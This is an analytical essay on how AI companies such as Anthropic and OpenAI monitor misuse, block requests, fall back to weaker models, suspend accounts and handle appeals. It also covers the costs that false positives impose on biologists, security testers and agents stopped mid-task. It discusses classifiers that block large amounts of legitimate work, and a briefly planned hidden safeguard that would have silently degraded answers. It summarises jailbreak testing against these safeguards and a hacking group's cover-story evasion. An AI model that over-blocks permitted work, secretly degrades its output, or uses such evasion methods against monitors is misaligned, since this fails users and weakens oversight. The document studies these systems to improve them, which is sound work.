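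OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that such cases show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty would take the decision away from people who must also consider the company's reputation. But if the law punished only missed reports, companies would report far too much to protect themselves, and the police would find it harder to spot the few serious cases. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

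The ban may have made the attacker harder to monitor. OpenAI's staff could see whether her conversations were becoming more specific while her first account was open, but after the ban they could see nothing until she returned, and then they didn't recognise her. For someone who talks about violence but has no clear plan, a company could instead block the violent replies, keep the account open and have a reviewer check it every few weeks. That would mean reading the private conversations of many people who will never hurt anyone, so the monitoring would need a strict time limit. It would also depend on the model reliably refusing to help, and by Follman's account ChatGPT did not reliably refuse.

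## Claude Fable 5: blocking single requests and accepting more false alarms

A company that blocks dangerous replies can often leave the user's account open. Anthropic took this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Models of this class are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had offered an earlier one only to selected organisations. It released the new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that route certain requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

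Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. A false positive usually gives the user a somewhat worse answer, so the company could accept far more of them than if each one locked a user out. But the false positives affected biologists and security workers heavily, and one of the original safeguards worked without the user's knowledge.

### How a request falls back

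According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the new classifiers look for four topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), and the development of frontier AI models. The cybersecurity classifiers check both what the user asks for and what the model writes.

The response to a flag depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. A developer's program that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. A mistaken flag can therefore give an app user a slightly worse answer, but it can stop a developer's software from working if there is no fallback.

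Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, describes the cybersecurity check in more detail. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations and screens all traffic. It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this system on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by other AI models. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because large-scale abuse depends on them.

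### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. "Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
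| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The high-risk category includes routine work by security testers. An honest test differs from an attack in who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed, and the text of a request can't prove either. A classifier that blocks this work regardless of the stated reason makes a cover story like the GTG-1002 hackers' much less useful, but it also blocks real testers.

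A count of false positives can leave out legitimate work that was blocked. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic uses the term for blocks that the classifier was not intended to make, so blocking an authorised security test counts as a correct block even though the tester loses legitimate work.

### What the safety margin buys

Anthropic deliberately blocks requests in the low-risk and benign categories, even though they are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin", which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that look almost innocent. It is also meant to leave room for error, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless material inside the margin.

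Suppose users send a million requests, of which ten are seriously harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks nine of the ten, along with 5,000 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it blocks an average of 9.9 of the ten, along with 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in 5,000 is harmful. If each false positive costs the user 50 cents in time and quality, the wider margin costs users an extra $22,500 and stops an average of 0.9 more harmful requests. It is worth having if a harmful reply would do more than $25,000 of damage, which a successful break-in could easily do.

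If the monitor banned the user instead of blocking the request, the same margin would be indefensible. Suppose the extra 45,000 requests came from different people, each of whom lost $1,000. The bans would cost $45 million, so each additional malicious user would have to be capable of $50 million of damage to justify them. A ban prevents more harm than a single block because it also stops the user's later requests, but it would have to prevent 2,000 times as much to justify the same margin.

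The 50-cent cost of a mistaken block assumes that the rest of the user's work continues, that the user knows about the block and so can rephrase the question or use another tool, and that Anthropic can correct the classifier quickly. If these conditions aren't met, each mistake costs more and the margin should shrink.

An attacker can also try again after a block, so blocking prevents little harm if repeated attempts eventually succeed. Anthropic reported at launch that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses, in more than 1,000 hours of searching. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. In another test, an automated attacker could make 400 attempts and go back a step whenever the classifier blocked it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives the attacker's success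 rate as 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, so neither figure predicts how often a real attack would succeed.

Anthropic doesn't expect to stop every jailbreak, but it wants them to take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Detecting them requires monitoring across many requests, which is one reason Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

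The gap between 5.4% and 56.6% also means that a flagged request goes to a model that is easier to misuse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. This is less alarming because Opus 4.8 was already available to the public, so an attacker could have used it directly. But it also means that the harm a fallback prevents, H, is only the extra damage that Fable could do beyond what Opus could.

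### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

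Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The company admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

If Anthropic is right that widely available models could do the same work, blocking this technique prevented almost no harm, and even a minor false positive would do more harm than the block prevented. The new classifier makes more sense as part of what it took to restore access to the model, which all its users had lost while the controls were in force. The government may have judged the danger differently, and the only detailed account of the tests comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

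Anthropic later relaxed some restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocks this search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version.

### Who got blocked

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and a session with one fallback counts the same as one in which every request falls back. Because misuse is rare, most of the blocked requests were probably harmless.

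Individual users' fallback rates can also differ widely from the average. If biology made up 4% of sessions and nearly all of those fell back, along with 1% of other sessions, the total would be about 5%. A biologist would then see a fallback in nearly every biology session, while an accountant might never see one.

Fable 5's safety classifier seems to have raised many false alarms on biology, chemistry and medicine. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June, put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The classifier blocked 43, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. It blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer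 security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The 36% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers chose half of their questions from biology, chemistry and medicine. The sample was also small, with only 15 questions per subject. If the classifier blocked one in twenty computer security questions, it would still let all 15 through nearly half the time. But the biology result is too lopsided to be due to chance. During the test, a blocked question also produced an error in Claude Code instead of an answer from Opus, and one such error can stop a larger job that several agents are working on.

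Users had the same problem with everyday questions. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) tested the complaints and found that simple questions about cancer made the app switch to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, although the same question got a normal response soon afterwards.

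Security researchers also complained that tasks as simple as analysing code set off the filters, and they blamed keywords, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Anthropic describes trained classifiers that distinguish kinds of work, but a user whose harmless request fails can't tell whether the filter is crude or cautious.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so developers can compare their scores to see how much the safeguards affect performance. paddo notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and attributes the loss to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

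Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmless research can look like harmful research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

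In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research. The change therefore mainly helped students, patients and clinicians, and a virologist might not have noticed it.

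One failed question costs such a researcher 50 cents, but repeated blocks that keep them from using the model for months also take away whatever advantage it would have given. This loss is smaller than a ban would cause, because Opus remains available, but it is far too large to treat the blocks as unrelated small inconveniences.

### The safeguard that users could not see

The original safeguard against people developing frontier AI models worked differently from the others. The first version of the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), said it would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, and no other model would take over. Willison and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* both quote the methods, which included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity.

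Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Critics worried that academics would unknowingly test a weakened model or get worse help with public-interest research. Anthropic gave way to the criticism late on 10 June, a day after the release, and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

Like silent logging, a hidden safeguard reveals less to attackers. But a wrongly flagged user won't know to rephrase the request, switch tools or complain, and may rely on the bad answer. If the safeguard wrongly affects one user in a thousand, the other 999 still can't tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can do. Anthropic expected that the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of AI research, but outsiders would have had no good way to check.

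Making a fallback visible is harder when software is using the model, because some of Anthropic's interfaces record the switch as an event that a person may never read. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, and that even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model they were getting. It gives a fallback rate of 100% on one programming test, ProgramBench, so a score from that test doesn't measure Fable 5 alone. A useful notice has to reach the person who will rely on the result and show which parts of the work the weaker model did.

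### Would a later release have been better?

Anthropic argues that a broad classifier let people use Fable 5 while the company worked on a narrower one. It estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by "weeks or months", which is believable because the August update came 59 days after the launch. At launch, Anthropic product executive Dianne Penn told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected harmless requests to fall back less often over time.

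The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that being sent back to Opus 5% of the time is annoying, but the practical alternative was using Opus all the time. That is a strong argument for releasing the model. A student whose biology question went to Opus 4.8 got the model she would have used the week before, whereas a ban would have taken away access she already had.

The argument does not cover a program that stops with an error, or a hidden loss of quality. It also weakens over time. By autumn, a biologist was comparing the help they got from Fable 5 with the help people in other professions got from it, rather than with what was available before its release.

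Without delaying the launch, Anthropic could have opened a programme for vetted biologists that day, instead of promising one in the coming weeks. Vetting people takes time, and the company had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before release. But it chose the release date, and it was charging twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models. Its customers bore much of the burden of its decision to launch before the classifiers were more precise.

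### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If the classifiers rarely blocked other topics, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

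Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared had added little safety. They may have disappeared because the classifier got better at recognising harmless work, or because Anthropic narrowed what it wants to block. Fable 5.2 still blocks security testing that involves breaking into systems and most biology research tasks.

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, and the 55% drop in blocks doesn't measure that. The Fable 5.1 system card comes closer to measuring it. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how many of them each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The comparison depends on the language model's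 judgement of which sessions were harmless, and it covers only cybersecurity. June's 36% is a false-positive rate, but it covers only a small set of exam questions and was measured before any of the later improvements.

The most useful figures would be the share of harmless requests blocked in ordinary use and the share of blocked requests that were harmless, both broken down by profession. An overall rate could fall sharply while security testers and virologists remained almost completely blocked.

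### Verified access

A better classifier can avoid flagging a harmless question about giraffes, but it can't do much for a virologist whose legitimate request looks just like a dangerous one. Telling those requests apart requires information about the person asking. Anthropic therefore lets some users prove who they are and then loosens the safeguards for them.

At launch, only selected partners could use Mythos 5 for cybersecurity. In September, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but the Cyber Verification Program would include the model only "in the near future". By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes, and organisations in either field could apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Business customers on the Enterprise plan can also use Mythos defensively without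 joining the cybersecurity programme, through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities but doesn't give them open-ended access to the model.

Verification works by changing p, the probability of misuse. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to write an exploit comes from an attacker, an attacker's successful request does $50,000 of damage, and a block costs a professional $20. Blocking is justified when p is above 0.04%, and here p is 0.1%, so the system should block all of these requests. If a verification programme admits 90% of the professionals and 1% of the attackers, only about one in 90,000 requests from verified users comes from an attacker. That puts p at about 0.001%, so the system should allow verified users' requests.

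The 10% of professionals who fail verification still get the fallback. They are likely to include freelancers, students and people at small organisations, who have less evidence to show a reviewer. Verification also makes accounts more attractive to steal, because a thief gets the stronger model with fewer safeguards. In this example, if attackers used stolen accounts to send one in 2,500 of the verified requests, p would return to the break-even probability. Anthropic would still have to monitor how verified customers use the model.

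## OpenAI's cybersecurity limits: suspending customers and stopping agents mid-task

With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to limit most mistakes to a single request. OpenAI's rules for its most capable models go further. Many businesses build products on these models through OpenAI's API, which lets their software call a model. A business whose traffic looks enough like hacking can lose access to the models for a week, and any agent working on a task when this happens leaves it unfinished.

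### When OpenAI withdraws access

OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities could be, and its two top ratings are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model rated High could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The first model with this rating was GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. According to Zvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out such abilities. GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical. OpenAI says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

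OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets the rules for API models rated High or Critical. It names two specialised models, GPT-5.6 Cyber (High) and GPT-6 Cyber (Critical), but OpenAI also treats all three general GPT-5.6 models as High. As written, the rules therefore cover not only security firms but also, for example, an online shop that uses GPT-5.6 Sol to write product descriptions.

Monitors look for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic. If the signs exceed "defined thresholds", OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model while it reviews the activity. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds. Doing so would help attackers stay below them, but without them an honest security firm can't tell how close it is to losing access. OpenAI expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but says it is still calibrating them and may sometimes flag legitimate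 work.

### An error in the middle of a reply

After OpenAI withdraws a customer's access, each request returns an error with the code cyber_policy, which the customer's software can recognise and use to alert someone. OpenAI also uses this code when it blocks single suspicious requests from customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and replies it doesn't keep. Those customers' software can't determine from the code alone whether OpenAI has blocked one request or withdrawn access for a week.

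Programs often retry after an error, which is sensible when the cause is a network fault. Retrying after this error resends the same suspicious text and could push the customer over the threshold. Software that receives this error code should stop and alert a person.

The error for a single request can also arrive while the model is still sending its reply. This can be dangerous if a program runs commands as they arrive. For example, if the reply is a script that deletes an old database table and then creates a new one, the program may receive and run only the deletion. The program should wait for the complete reply before running anything.

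OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a method for GPT-5 that currently covers risky biology and chemistry. OpenAI can hold back the whole reply to a suspicious user until an extra check has finished, and if the reply fails, the user receives none of it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra instead pause a reply when a classifier sees signs of harmful content coming, while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. Most users never wait, but someone whose reply fails the check may already have part of it.

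### One user or the whole organisation

With each request, a business can send OpenAI a safety identifier, a code that stands for one of its end users. OpenAI suggests making the code by scrambling the user's email address, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. If a user looks like an attacker, OpenAI may withdraw access from that user alone, "after human review and warnings". If the business doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may withdraw access from the entire organisation.

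Suppose a business has 5,000 users, each of whom would lose $5 a day without the model, and one of them is about to do $100,000 of damage over a week. Suspending the whole organisation for seven days would cost the other 4,999 users about $175,000, which is more than the damage it would prevent, even if OpenAI were certain of the misuse. Suspending only the suspected user would cost $35 if the monitor is wrong, so it is worthwhile once the probability of misuse passes about 0.035%.

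As the rule is worded, OpenAI promises human review and warnings before the $35 mistake but not before the $175,000 one. Safeguarding only against the smaller mistake would be backwards, but the rule may just be loosely worded, and OpenAI may well review both.

Suspending an organisation without warning can be justified, because the organisation may itself be the attacker. A company that opened its account a few days ago and sends only attack code doesn't deserve notice. An established business with thousands of users usually does, because it can identify the culprit from its own records. If that takes four hours and the damage comes at a steady rate, the attacker does about $2,400 more harm in the meantime, which is far less than the cost of cutting everyone off.

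Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, and its customers have complained about broad blocks under its content rules. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, wrote that Microsoft had blocked a whole service whose users included medical students, who sometimes uploaded study material with explicit medical terms. Alvarez had expected Microsoft to refuse only the offending request. A reply in *AzureOpenAI Error*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, describes such blocks as known behaviour that has affected customers load-testing their systems before a launch. It recommends opening a support ticket and explaining the test.

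OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends user identifiers because they make it less likely that one user's misuse disrupts everyone else. However, they depend on the business being honest. A criminal who controls the business's account can invent a new identifier for every request, so that no single "user" reaches the threshold. OpenAI therefore still needs to be able to suspend organisations. A blocked person can also sign up with the business again under another email address, which OpenAI asks businesses to prevent.

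### What the seven days mean

The cybersecurity rules and the general GPT-5 checks both mention seven days, but they mean nearly opposite things.

| | Cybersecurity limits on High and Critical models | General safety checks on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets them off | Suspicious cybersecurity activity above a threshold | An organisation repeatedly reaching high risk thresholds |
| What the organisation gets first | Errors, because access has gone | An error and a warning email |
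| What the seven days are | The time until access returns, unless an appeal succeeds sooner | The usual time the requests can continue before access ends |
| What happens to a single end user | Temporary loss of access | A complete block, if OpenAI is highly confident |

OpenAI mentions the period in its cybersecurity rules only in the advice on appeals, which tells customers to contact support if they want access back "before the 7-day period ends." OpenAI doesn't say there how quickly support will answer, and a successful appeal that takes six days would restore access only one day early.

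A fixed suspension period makes sense as a maximum. If a reviewer clears the customer on the first day, OpenAI should restore access at once without waiting for an appeal, because the other six days would only harm the customer. If nobody reviews the case within seven days, a real attacker also regains access.

The block on a single GPT-5 user is much harsher. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock" an identifier. A business could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but it could help a real offender evade the block in the same way. OpenAI requires high confidence before it blocks a user like this, and it should also have a person check the case first, because it can't lift the block if it made a mistake.

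### The separate safeguards in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't follow the API rules. At the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, if a classifier detected suspicious activity, Codex sent the entire request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*).

Some users weren't told when Codex switched models. On 12 February, a subscriber who posted *Ask HN* (2026) noticed that Codex had suddenly become much slower, turned on its logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This happened again later, although the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes a notice saying that notifications would be added to every version of Codex. By the end of April, according to Vaughan, users could see when Codex had switched models.

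OpenAI had warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that while it calibrated its monitors, they might affect developers doing security work. Some of the people affected in February may have had no connection with such work. An anonymous commenter under a post by usefulposter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. Neither the comment nor OpenAI's announcement gives the number of people flagged or how many of the flags were wrong.

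With GPT-5.6, Codex delays a suspicious request instead. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an automated check runs before the reply, which then either continues or never appears. According to an earlier version of that page, after many risky requests the checks could run for a while on everything the account sent to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. Users could retry on Luna, a less capable GPT-5.6 model, but Codex wouldn't switch them to it without telling them.

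A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in a chat, but an agent may call the model hundreds of times for one task. If each check took five seconds, a task with 400 calls would take about 33 minutes longer, which is still far better than losing access for a week.

Security professionals can apply for looser limits through a programme called Daybreak. Its first tier, Blue, is for general defensive work, and Red is for testing systems by breaking into them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's testing, ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, the version for Blue members to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red members can use, to 95%. A professional who writes exploits therefore gains almost nothing from Blue. These figures reflect how much OpenAI intends to withhold at each tier, so they aren't false-positive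 rates.

Monitoring can also flag Codex users after they finish a task. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer reports receiving a "Cyber Abuse" warning about a day after testing code that Codex had written and finishing the task. If OpenAI suspended an account at that point, it would be too late to affect the suspicious task and would interrupt whatever the account's agents were doing the next day.

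### A payment run stopped halfway

A wholesaler's agent, for example, might be paying 200 suppliers on a Friday evening. For each supplier, it checks the invoice, tells the bank to pay, records the payment in the accounts and sends an email. Meanwhile, a colleague has been using an OpenAI model to test the company's website for security holes. The company doesn't send identifiers, so OpenAI suspends the whole company. The agent has just told the bank to pay supplier 120, and its next call to the model returns the cyber_policy error.

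| Suppliers | State of the work | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 119 | Paid, recorded and emailed | The accounts; the money only if the bank or the supplier returns it; not the emails |
| 120 | Paid, but not recorded or emailed | The same, once somebody notices |
| 121 to 200 | Not started | Nothing to undo, but the payments may be late |

The error goes to a program on a Friday evening. Unless someone has set the program to raise an alarm, the company may not find out until supplier 150 phones on Monday to ask for the money. OpenAI lets businesses route enforcement notices about a particular identifier to their own support or investigation staff, but this company has no identifiers.

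On Monday an employee starts an agent from a different provider and tells it to pay everyone whom the accounts show as unpaid. As a result, supplier 120 is paid twice. To prevent this, the company's software should record each payment before sending it, with a reference number that the bank accepts only once. The new agent can then ask the bank whether payment 120 went through. If the agent sends the payment again by mistake, the bank rejects the duplicate.

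Moving records from one database to another can be easier to interrupt. Many databases can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops before the transaction is complete, the database discards the unfinished changes. But discarding changes to the wholesaler's accounts doesn't reverse a bank payment or recall an email that has already been sent.

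Suspension also doesn't stop everything an agent has started, so it can prevent less harm than it seems to. The model runs on OpenAI's computers, but the agent's tools often run on the customer's. If the agent had written and started a script to pay all 200 suppliers, the script would keep running without the model. An attacker's program would also keep copying files.

Stopping an agent mid-task can also create a security risk. Suppose an agent's task is to turn off part of a firewall, move data, and then turn the firewall back on. If OpenAI stops the agent before the last step, the customer's systems stay exposed. The cost of a wrongful suspension, C, then includes the damage from any break-in that follows, which could be much larger than the value of the lost work.

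### Stopping, pausing or taking away tools

A hard stop is the simplest response, and the provider can impose it without the customer's help. Other options are to pause the agent before its next consequential step, such as a payment or a deletion, or to take away only its riskiest tools.

| Response | What happens to the payment run | What an attacker's agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | It may end between a payment and its record | Nothing new, though programs it has started keep running |
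| Pause before the next consequential step | The agent records payment 120 and waits before paying 121 | Anything the software doesn't recognise as consequential |
| Loss of selected tools | The agent can't pay, but it can compare the accounts with the bank and list what remains | Anything its remaining tools allow |

Suppose a hard stop costs a company $2,000 in staff time and late fees if it is innocent, and prevents $50,000 of harm if the agent is working for an attacker. A pause costs the innocent company $100 and prevents $49,000 of harm from an attacker. The pause is better than doing nothing once the probability of misuse passes 0.2%. The hard stop costs an innocent company $1,900 more than the pause and prevents $1,000 more harm from an attacker, so it is better than the pause only when the probability of misuse is above about 66%.

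This depends on whether the software can identify consequential steps. Payments and deletions are fairly easy to recognise, but reading a file of passwords can look harmless. If a pause prevented only $20,000 of harm because an attacker's agent could still read so much during it, the hard stop would be better at any probability above 6%. A provider should be much quicker to stop an agent completely when it suspects data theft.

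Zvi suggests extra protection for the handful of commands that cause most accidental data loss by coding agents. The agent would have to stop and consider whether the command was really necessary. Zvi acknowledges that an agent could get the same result with other commands, but only if it were trying to get around the restriction. A malicious user would be trying to do that, so a short list of dangerous commands works much better against accidents than against misuse.

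A pause has to be short to keep its advantage over a hard stop. If nobody looks at the case until Monday, the agent's login to the bank may have expired and the payments will be late, much as they would be after a hard stop. Even then, the agent will have stopped between two suppliers instead of partway through paying one.

OpenAI asks customers to build some of these controls themselves. If an agent can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, their software should check that the customer has authorised each one before it happens. It should deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves, and "fail closed", meaning that nothing goes ahead when no reviewer is available. Failing closed is sound for a payment, but if an agent has turned off a firewall, waiting for a reviewer would leave it off. A simple timer outside the agent's control should therefore restore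 the firewall.

Codex has similar controls. The version that runs on a user's own computer keeps network access off by default, and the user can allow it for chosen websites only. Without a network connection, an agent can still edit code but can't easily send stolen files anywhere. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI is urging Daybreak members to use a mode that checks actions needing extra permissions before they run and can block those with a significant risk of destruction.

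A weaker model could also take over, as happened in Codex in February. This does little harm in a chat, but an agent would have to hand over its work in the middle of a plan. The weaker model might misread what the stronger one had already done and, for example, pay a supplier twice. For a long task, it is safer to pause at the end of a step and let a person decide whether the weaker model should continue.

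OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists milder measures the company could take when risk rises, including lowering usage quotas and making users log in again. Requiring a new login helps against someone who has stolen an account, and takes the real owner only a minute. But an agent processing payments overnight can't log in by itself, so the same measure could stop the payments until morning.

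When an organisation has one suspicious user, it would make sense to cut off that user at once and give everyone else's agents ten minutes to reach a safe stopping point. Those agents aren't under suspicion, so the delay would do almost no harm. OpenAI would need to tell the two groups apart. Even without identifiers, it could perhaps suspend a single project, since it already approves Daybreak access for particular projects within an organisation.

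The suspect's agent shouldn't get ten minutes, or even a last turn to summarize its work. An attacker could use the summary to hand the work to someone else, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with Claude's notes. An innocent customer also needs a record, but ordinary software can keep it. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a log of every tool call in a Codex session. With a log like that on its own computers, the wholesaler could see that the agent had sent payment 120 and never recorded it, even if OpenAI had not restored the company's access.

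## Mistaken bans at AI companies and what the appeal figures show

Customers can use their own logs to find what an agent left unfinished, but only the provider can undo a mistaken suspension. The provider often learns of the mistake from the customer's complaint. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many banned users appeal and how many of them win. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, and users won about 25 times as many appeals as in that earlier period (Anthropic, 2026).

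| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate | Share of bans reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

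Anthropic's overturn rate, the share of appeals that users win, more than tripled between the last two periods, and the company doesn't explain why. Its monitors may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have banned more people who could easily prove their innocence.

Delays in deciding appeals can also distort the rate. Anthropic published the latest figures on 23 July, when some people who appealed in June were probably still waiting for an answer. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were undecided, users had won 14% of the decided ones.

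Comparisons with the earlier periods are less reliable. Anthropic (2025) described the bans in late 2024 and the next half-year as enforcement of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may not do with Claude. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude. The company may have counted bans for those breaches all along, or it may have only started then.

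### Why successful appeals don't measure mistakes

The false-positive rate for bans is the share of legitimate users whom Anthropic bans. Calculating it requires the number of legitimate accounts and the number of wrong bans, and Anthropic's figures include neither. The figures also aren't enough to calculate the share of bans that were wrong, because Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. A spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, and an innocent person with a free account may find it easier to switch to another chatbot.

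Very different numbers of mistakes could therefore produce the same published figures. Suppose that only wrongly banned users win appeals:

| | Fewer mistakes | More mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 105,000 | 840,000 |
| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | 50% | 10% |
| Share of their appeals that succeed | 80% | 50% |
| Successful appeals | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of all bans that were wrong | 0.9% | 7.4% |

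In both cases, appeals would total 398,000 if about 3% of the rightly banned users appealed, so the number of appeals doesn't help us choose between the two cases. If Anthropic had 100 million legitimate accounts, its false-positive rate would be about 0.1% in the first case and 0.8% in the second.

The share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong could be even lower than the 0.37% it reversed. Some rule-breakers persuade a company to reinstate them, and a company may also forgive a user it banned correctly.

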